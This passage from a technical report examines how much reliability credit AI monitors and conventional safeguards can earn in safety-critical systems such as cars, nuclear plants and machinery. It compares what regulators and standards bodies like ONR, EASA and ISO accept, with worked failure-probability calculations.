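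Suppose a car's conventional brake covers 60% of the AI's dangerous failures and has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 for those. By the accident formula, about 40% of the dangerous failures then lead to accidents. An AI monitor with 95% coverage and a pfd of 0.05 would reduce this to about 10%. If those figures were right, the AI monitor would probably be the safer choice, but the brake's figures are much easier to defend. Retraining the network or a week of fog could make the AI monitor's figures wrong without anyone noticing.

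### Changing the conditions, sensors and layers

Operators can sometimes avoid the choice by changing where the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on an isolated track instead of a shared road, so its guard does not need to recognise pedestrians or other vehicles. In a factory, a light curtain around a robot can detect anyone who enters, without identifying them.

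However, the restriction has to remove the hazard. Uber's car could drive itself only on routes that the company had mapped in advance, but this did not keep people off the road. The city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in one day along the stretch of road near the crash site, although a nearby event may have raised the number.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which engineers design a system, into smaller "micro-ODDs", each with its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, a camera with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car. Each guard has an easier task and should raise fewer false alarms. However, the system needs an additional component to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard. If it selects the traffic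 guard on a motorway, the car may brake too late, so this component needs the same assurance as the guards.

More sensors help most when the guard can use them without the AI. Radar can measure the distance to a metal object in the dark, for example, but recognising a pedestrian from several sensors still tends to require trained models. For that case, Bloomfield and Rushby favour a local model that predicts what each sensor should detect next. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the data, the system flags the mismatch and searches for an explanation, such as a white lorry that has moved in front of the vehicle and blends into the sky. It can slow down or change lanes while it checks. In Tempe, such a system might have flagged the repeated change in an object's classification from vehicle to unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest confidence from the approach and would still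 add a conventional backup.

With such a backup, an AI monitor can handle most problems early and gently, and the brake acts only if the AI monitor fails. Suppose the AI monitor misses 10% of dangerous failures and the brake alone misses 40%. In the worst case, the brake misses every failure that the AI monitor misses, and the two together let 10% through. If their misses were independent, they would let 4% through. Using different sensors for the two makes a result near 4% more likely, but we would have to test both together to find out how close they come.

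### The credit an AI monitor can carry

Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about one in a thousand, and strong assurance with one in a billion. An AI monitor could at best aim for one in a thousand, and even that is ambitious. Testers would need to see the monitor catch about 4,600 dangerous AI failures without missing any to support that rate at 99% confidence.

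A tenfold reduction is more realistic. To show with the same confidence that the monitor misses no more than one in ten dangerous failures, testers would need to present it with 44 and see it catch them all. Simulators could supply that many, although the monitor may perform differently on real images. Tenfold is also the maximum reduction allowed under IEC 61511 for a control system not built to the standard, so it is a reasonable limit for a component whose reliability is even harder to establish.

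None of the learned monitors for landing qualifies for anywhere near that much credit. Even together, they would at most halve the rate of undetected errors, and only on images like those in the test. An AI monitor that shares the main AI's camera or training data should get no credit for catching failures from those sources unless tests of the two AIs together show that it does.

An assessor who gives the monitor no credit can still use its output as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which count breaches of a limit stricter than needed to prevent accidents. For example, a car might have to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If an AI monitor reports that one car breaches this limit far more often than the rest of the fleet, that car's sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet breaches it more often than the safety case assumed, the operator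 has a reason to re-examine the safety case before anyone is hurt. A low count is weaker evidence, because the monitor cannot count breaches involving pedestrians it failed to detect.

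## What do standards and regulators accept?

Few of the texts that discuss AI in safety functions are legally binding. British nuclear law requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable but leaves the method open, and the operator's site licence requires an adequate safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes guidance to help its inspectors judge whether a safety case meets these requirements. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition issued for consultation, still allows an operator to take a different approach if it achieves equivalent safety. The guidance is influential nonetheless, and the part on ordinary computers already limits the reliability an operator could claim for an AI system.

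### Numerical limits for computers

ONR's guide on computer-based safety systems dates from December 2023 and is due for review in December 2026. It treats a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 as the best figure that an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Less important systems have weaker limits:

| Class of system | Figure normally acceptable | Best figure with strong evidence | Development methods expected |
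|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (most important) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | SIL 4 |
| Class 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | SIL 2 |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | SIL 1 |

For systems that act continuously, the same numbers are dangerous failures per year. ONR expects 95 to 99% confidence in each figure. A risk model of the whole plant normally uses best estimates, for which 50% confidence can be enough. At 50% confidence, about 7,000 failure-free tests support a pfd of 0.0001, compared with 46,000 at 99%. The same system can therefore have a lower pfd in the risk model than in the engineering argument, and an assessor should check which pfd a document gives.

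To claim these figures, the operator needs both test results and what ONR calls production excellence, which means good practice at every stage from the first specification to the commissioned system. People independent of the supplier then have to examine the finished product, for example by analysing its source code. If they find many faults, the operator has to go back through the production process and show that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, as well as getting those faults corrected.

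Both requirements are hard for a trained model to meet, since it lacks a complete specification and its source code reveals little about its learned behaviour. Adelard, the consultancy that studied AI for ONR, suggests considering more detailed arguments about particular properties of an AI system instead. ONR has not adopted this suggestion in the guide, so an operator has no established way to justify a pfd of even 0.01 for an AI component.

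An operator can avoid the problem by claiming very little reliability, because the guide's expectations for software apply only when the claim is better than 0.3 failures per demand or per year. They would not apply to the heated vessel's AI controller, which has 0.5 dangerous failures a year. The equivalent limit in IEC 61511 is about 0.09 failures a year.

The guide also limits what an operator can gain by combining several weak claims. Suppose three AI tools each help to prevent the same accident, and the operator claims a pfd of 0.3 for each. Multiplying these gives a combined pfd of 0.027, but ONR expects the combined claim for such systems to be no better than about 0.1 in any one accident sequence. To claim a lower pfd, the operator may have to treat each tool as a safety system and provide the full evidence for it.

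### Two computer systems together

The guide gives an overall requirement of 0.0000001 for reactor protection at Sizewell B, typically obtained by multiplying 0.001 for the primary system by 0.0001 for the secondary. Multiplying the figures relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple hardware.

ONR does not extend this reasoning to two complex computer systems. Whether an operator can show that they are independent enough to multiply their figures "remains an open question despite significant research", according to the guide. That research includes the conservative method of Littlewood and Povyakalo, which replaces the assumption of independence with a stated doubt, but ONR evidently does not yet accept multiplication as a general rule. Where a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material and the required pfd is below 0.0001, ONR expects a simple hardware system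 as the second layer.

ONR may accept two diverse computer systems as a special case if the operator examines all the relevant scientific and technical issues, reviews precedents and keeps up with new research. An independent assessor must also examine every factor that could make both systems fail together. For two neural networks, the assessor would have to account for the measured overlaps between models trained for the same task, and the operator would have hardly any precedents to review. Such an application seems unlikely to succeed at present, although the guide does not forbid it.

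The draft principles give the same reasoning in more general terms. Redundancy protects against independent failures but not against shared design or software errors, so common-cause failure limits the reliability of a group, however many channels it has. If an operator cannot demonstrate the required reliability for one programmable system, it may divide the requirement between diverse systems, such as ones that use different technologies. Two networks from different suppliers are probably too similar to count as different technologies. A network and a relay circuit clearly do count, but the operator then knows how to demonstrate only the relay circuit's share of the requirement.

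The draft's passage on producing safety cases mentions AI only as a tool for helping to write them. The owner has to check the generated material and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content. An operator who uses AI for control must rely on the general engineering principles, including the expectation that reliability claims account for novelty and operating experience.

### What three nuclear regulators agree on

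*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out joint principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance. One regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not oblige the others to accept it.

The regulators say that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability, and conclude that the system's integrity may have to come from its architecture. Conventional components could limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that trust in the system rests on those limits. Alternatively, another independent system "of sufficient reliability" could manage the consequences of an AI failure. The paper gives no number for "sufficient", but if the assessor cannot give the AI any reliability credit, the independent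 system has to meet the whole reliability requirement by itself.

How much protection an AI system needs also depends on whether anyone can check its output before it takes effect. An AI tool that helps design a safety system could introduce a serious error, but engineers have time to find it. If AI optimises a control or protection algorithm in operation, there may be no time for a check, so either the AI has to work or more robust components have to deal with its failure. The regulators consider AI very difficult to justify where the consequences of failure are severe, and they acknowledge that in some uses conventional technology may not be able to intervene effectively.

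The paper only briefly discusses running several AI systems together. The regulators expect redundancy, diversity and separation to remain useful, and they do not want safety to depend wholly on any one layer. They give no rule for how much credit a second AI system deserves, but they point out that AI systems installed at several reactor sites could suffer a common-cause failure. If ten reactors use the same model, any blind spot in it is present at all ten.

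Even an AI system with no safety function can increase risk. The paper describes one that analyses maintenance data for a reactor's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip. If demands on the reactor protection system rise from one a year to three and its probability of failure on demand stays the same, failures to shut down become three times as frequent, although the AI has no connection to the protection system.

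### Adelard's deployment categories

The two reports that Adelard completed for ONR in March 2026 are research, and ONR is free to ignore their recommendations. They sort possible uses of AI into four categories:

| Category | Example | What keeps the risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when parts need maintenance | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Some safety risk that the wider system can bound | AI control within hard limits, or an AI trip with a conventional backup | Conventional limits and monitors catch most failures |
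| Some safety risk that is hard to bound | A deep network whose decisions a set of rules or a simpler model can veto | The consequences are tolerable, for example because a safe state exists |
| Safety-critical but constrained | AI whose failure would significantly affect a safety function | Strict limits on the AI's design and use, and evidence that it reduces larger risks |

Adelard recommends starting with simpler, less critical uses and learning from them. It places the nuclear industry early in a first phase of one to two years of research. In a second phase, within about five years, regulators might accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses. AI systems in control rooms belong to a third phase, three to ten years away. These dates depend on how much the industry wants AI and how fast research progresses.

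The second category matters most for an AI controller with a conventional safeguard. For this category, Adelard calls for research on how much monitors and guards can reduce risk, and on ensembles (groups of AI models that work together). It also calls for research on ensembles in the third category. The reports therefore give no figure for the credit an assessor could assign to monitors and guards or to ensembles.

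The third category allows a simpler AI model to act as the monitor. Adelard's reason is that engineers can understand and check a small decision tree more easily than a deep network. That helps, but a decision tree trained on the same mislabelled images may make the same mistake as the network. Hand-written rules would avoid this particular shared cause if their author did not derive them from the same data.

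Adelard grades the risk partly by whether conventional monitors or people can detect the AI's failures. If a failure would have a minor effect on a safety function, the risk is low when the failure is easy to detect and medium when it is not. For a significant effect, the grades are medium and high respectively. Adelard leaves out how often failures occur because it considers this hard to determine for AI. This is reasonable for sorting proposals, but before accepting a trip, an assessor still needs an upper limit on the number of demands.

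In some uses, a conventional program can check the AI's answer before anyone acts on it. Adelard gives the example of testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. The AI can then fail often, provided that the check reliably rejects bad plans. Most of the burden of proof shifts to the digital twin, which must be accurate in the unusual states that the AI's plans might produce.

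For other uses, Adelard expects a person to take over when the AI fails, since a conventional system could rarely do the same job. This is in tension with ONR's draft principles, under which safety systems should respond automatically to all fast-acting faults. For power reactors, no critical safety function should need human action for about 30 minutes after a fault, unless the operator justifies an exception. A person can therefore take over an AI's optimising work, but an automatic system must still provide protection. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that someone who supervises a usually reliable AI may stop watching closely and no longer be an effective backup.

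### The British sandbox

ONR has also discussed specific proposals with industry in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and operators explore a new technology without making a formal decision about it. *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes ONR's seven-month project with four nuclear companies. The report does not represent a formal regulatory position. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency ran a pilot with two other uses of AI.

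One proposal would use two AI components to inspect radiographs of welds for pores, cracks, poor fusion and other defects. The first would separate images with defects from those without, and the second would decide which defects need action. A qualified radiographer would review only a sample of the decisions. The target is the current industry standard, which is to demonstrate with 95% confidence that the system detects 90% of the defects that need action.

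The two components work in sequence, so the second provides no redundancy. If the first finds 90% of the serious defects and the second correctly classifies 90% of those, only 81% are both found and correctly classified. If the components perform equally well, each would have to succeed about 95% of the time to meet the target. Demonstrating the target takes 29 serious defects with no misses, by the same arithmetic as for a beta-factor of 0.1. Collecting that many may be difficult because well-made welds have few defects, so the companies may have to use synthetic images or images from other applications.

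The radiographer's sample would help reveal that the AI was getting worse, but it would catch few individual mistakes. If the radiographer rechecked a random 5% of the cleared images, about 95% of the defects the AI had missed would go undetected. An assessor should therefore treat sampling as a check on the claimed detection rate and give it almost no credit as a second channel.

In another proposal, for nuclear waste, an AI component would pick out certain items by sight, a job that people do now, and a gamma detector without AI would verify their radioactivity. The detector is close to an ideal independent safeguard in that it uses a different physical principle from the camera and measures the relevant property directly.

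The AI currently detects about 80% of the items it should, so it would miss about 20 in every 100. A gamma check confined to the items the AI picks out would catch those chosen by mistake, but not those it missed. To catch missed items, the operator would also have to measure the remaining waste or keep some of the manual inspection. The existing manual process has sent no items to the wrong waste category, and the companies want to preserve that record while working faster.

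The companies also discussed an AI component that estimates from video how runny drops of radioactive sludge are, which would help an operator decide how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to get at least two drops right in every set of three. If each estimate were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, about 97% of sets would meet the target. But the same network would process all three drops, probably using video from the same camera. A misleading reflection or an unfamiliar kind of sludge could cause errors on all three, so testers should score complete sets instead of calculating the set success rate from single-drop accuracy.

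ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether they meet the safety requirements depends on their detailed design. The finding has little bearing on AI in a shutdown system, because in some of the cases the AI played only a small part and other steps in the work reduced the consequences of its errors. None of the proposals ran several AI systems in parallel, so the project provides no precedent for redundancy credit.

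ONR offers a way to introduce AI despite uncertainty about its reliability. An operator can begin with strict controls, count the AI's errors in early operation, and relax the controls that turn out to be unnecessary. The operator has to design the facility so that these changes are possible. This approach suits waste sorting, where errors are frequent enough to count. Early operation would give almost no evidence about a failure expected once in 10,000 demands.

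The sandbox report and Adelard appear to differ on how much an operator must recheck after a change. ONR wants an impact assessment to determine this, since not every change requires complete revalidation. Adelard thinks any change to the training data or process probably does require it. The two positions are compatible if ONR means changes outside the model, such as a new display. For a retrained model, it is safer to plan for complete revalidation, as Adelard's position implies.

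### General industry and machinery

Outside the nuclear industry, the closest text to the question is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, from 2024. It is a technical report, so it provides information and contains no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. The heated vessel can illustrate the main levels:

| Usage level | Meaning | Example for the vessel |
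|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI makes decisions within the safety function | A network decides when to trip |
| A2 | AI is in the safety system but does not decide | A network looks for signs of a faulty trip sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Engineers use AI while developing the safety system | AI helps to write or test the trip's code |
| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An AI controller creates demands on the trip |
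| D | AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A separate network forecasts sales |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to provide the missing evidence, and engineers can identify those methods. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A small decision tree might belong to Class I and a deep network to Class II or III, depending on the task and the available evidence.

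It describes several architectures, including a supervision function that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits and another that detects trouble and switches to a different system. These correspond to the output limits and the Simplex design. It also discusses redundant and diverse AI models, but gives no formula for how much adding models lowers the probability of failure. ISO and IEC set out to expand this material in TS 22440, a technical specification with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A specification can state requirements that an auditor can check, but companies have to follow it only if a law, contract or regulator requires it.

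The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding law, and its main provisions apply from 20 January 2027. It covers safety components with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. To certify such a component, or machinery with such a system built in, a manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products.

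The legal rule's term "self-evolving" fits a component that keeps learning in service better than one whose weights are fixed before sale. The rule therefore applies most clearly to the kind of AI that is hardest to defend, since Adelard considers continued learning infeasible to justify in most cases. Manufacturers of components with fixed weights have to establish whether the rule covers their products.

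For machinery with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation requires that the control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A conventional barrier or position limit is an obvious way to enforce the movement space. The regulation sets no failure probability for that safeguard and gives no particular credit for duplicating the AI, so the manufacturer has to justify the design in its risk assessment.

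### Cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults and lets developers split a requirement between independent elements. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough, such as when a network fails to detect a pedestrian.

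Under ISO/PAS 8800, a developer derives safety requirements for the AI and builds an argument that the AI meets them. Redundancy and monitoring during operation can support that argument, but the developer still has to show that these measures work against the particular errors they are meant to address. The standard has no table that lets two redundant networks each meet a fixed, lower requirement.

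In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Aircraft designers can sometimes develop individual software parts to a lower level of rigour when independent parts back each other up. For the time being, EASA did not want designers to lower the levels of items inside an AI component. It also expected to keep machine learning out of functions that need the highest levels of rigour.

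EASA is more favourable to conventional safeguards. Where evidence about the AI leaves too much residual risk, its concept paper proposes an additional layer of protection, such as a monitor that watches the AI's output, disables the AI when necessary and hands over to a traditional backup system. This is essentially the arrangement in ASTM F3269. The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, which includes acceptable means of compliance. Applicants may use other means of compliance if they show that these meet the same rules.

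### Where the bodies agree and differ

The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Does it bind? | Credit for several AI systems | Non-AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR guide on computer-based systems | No, but inspectors use it | Multiplying figures for two complex computer systems is an open question | Expects simple hardware where the requirement is below 0.0001 |
| ONR draft principles | No, and issued for consultation | Common causes limit the benefit | Favours diverse technologies and separation |
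| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | No | No figure | Output limits or an independent, sufficiently reliable system |
| Adelard | No | Needs research | Useful, but the amount of risk reduction needs research |
| ONR sandbox | No | None of the cases tested it | Several independent layers |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Describes designs without a figure | Describes supervision and switching |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | No specific credit | Limits on task and movement, without a required design |
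| ISO/PAS 8800 | Only if a contract or regulator adopts it | Depends on the developer's argument | Depends on the developer's argument |
| EASA concept paper | No | No reduced rigour within an AI component for now | Monitor with a traditional backup |

None of these texts specifies a fixed reduction in failure probability for adding a second AI system. This is sometimes because engineers cannot demonstrate that the systems are independent, and sometimes because the text does not use failure probabilities for software at all. In either case, an applicant can install several AI systems but has to provide its own evidence for any reliability credit.

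Regulators and standards bodies differ more on what evidence is enough for a conventional safeguard. A British nuclear inspector can compare a reliability claim with a numerical limit. A machine manufacturer has to satisfy a notified body about the whole risk assessment, and an aircraft designer has to show that the development process was rigorous enough. The same relay circuit could therefore need three different safety arguments, even if it protected people equally well in each setting.

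Suppose the heated vessel stands on a British nuclear site, where a burst could release a large amount of radioactive material. The operator wants no more than one burst in a million years. The AI controller fails dangerously 0.5 times a year, and the operator claims no better rate for it. Under ONR's limit, the operator can claim a pfd no lower than 0.0001 for a computer-based trip. With that trip alone, one burst would be expected every 20,000 years.

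The operator therefore adds a simple hardware trip with a pfd of 0.01. If the assessor accepts that the two trips are independent, they fail together on one demand in a million. That gives one burst in two million years, which is half the permitted risk. A second AI controller would change the calculation only if it reduced the number of demands, and the operator would need operating records to show that.

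The other half of the permitted risk has to cover AI failures that neither trip can detect. At 0.5 AI failures a year, only one failure in a million may go undetected by both trips. ONR tells inspectors to reject a claim that a complex computer system's self-checks find 100% of its hardware faults, and an inspector would probably be just as suspicious of a claim that the trips cover every AI failure. Testing cannot establish so small a share, since the failure-free formula would require about 4.6 million dangerous AI failures at 99% confidence. The operator instead needs a physical argument that the vessel can burst only by overheating, that no part of it can overheat without a trip sensor registering the rise, and that no AI command can heat the vessel faster than the trips can respond.
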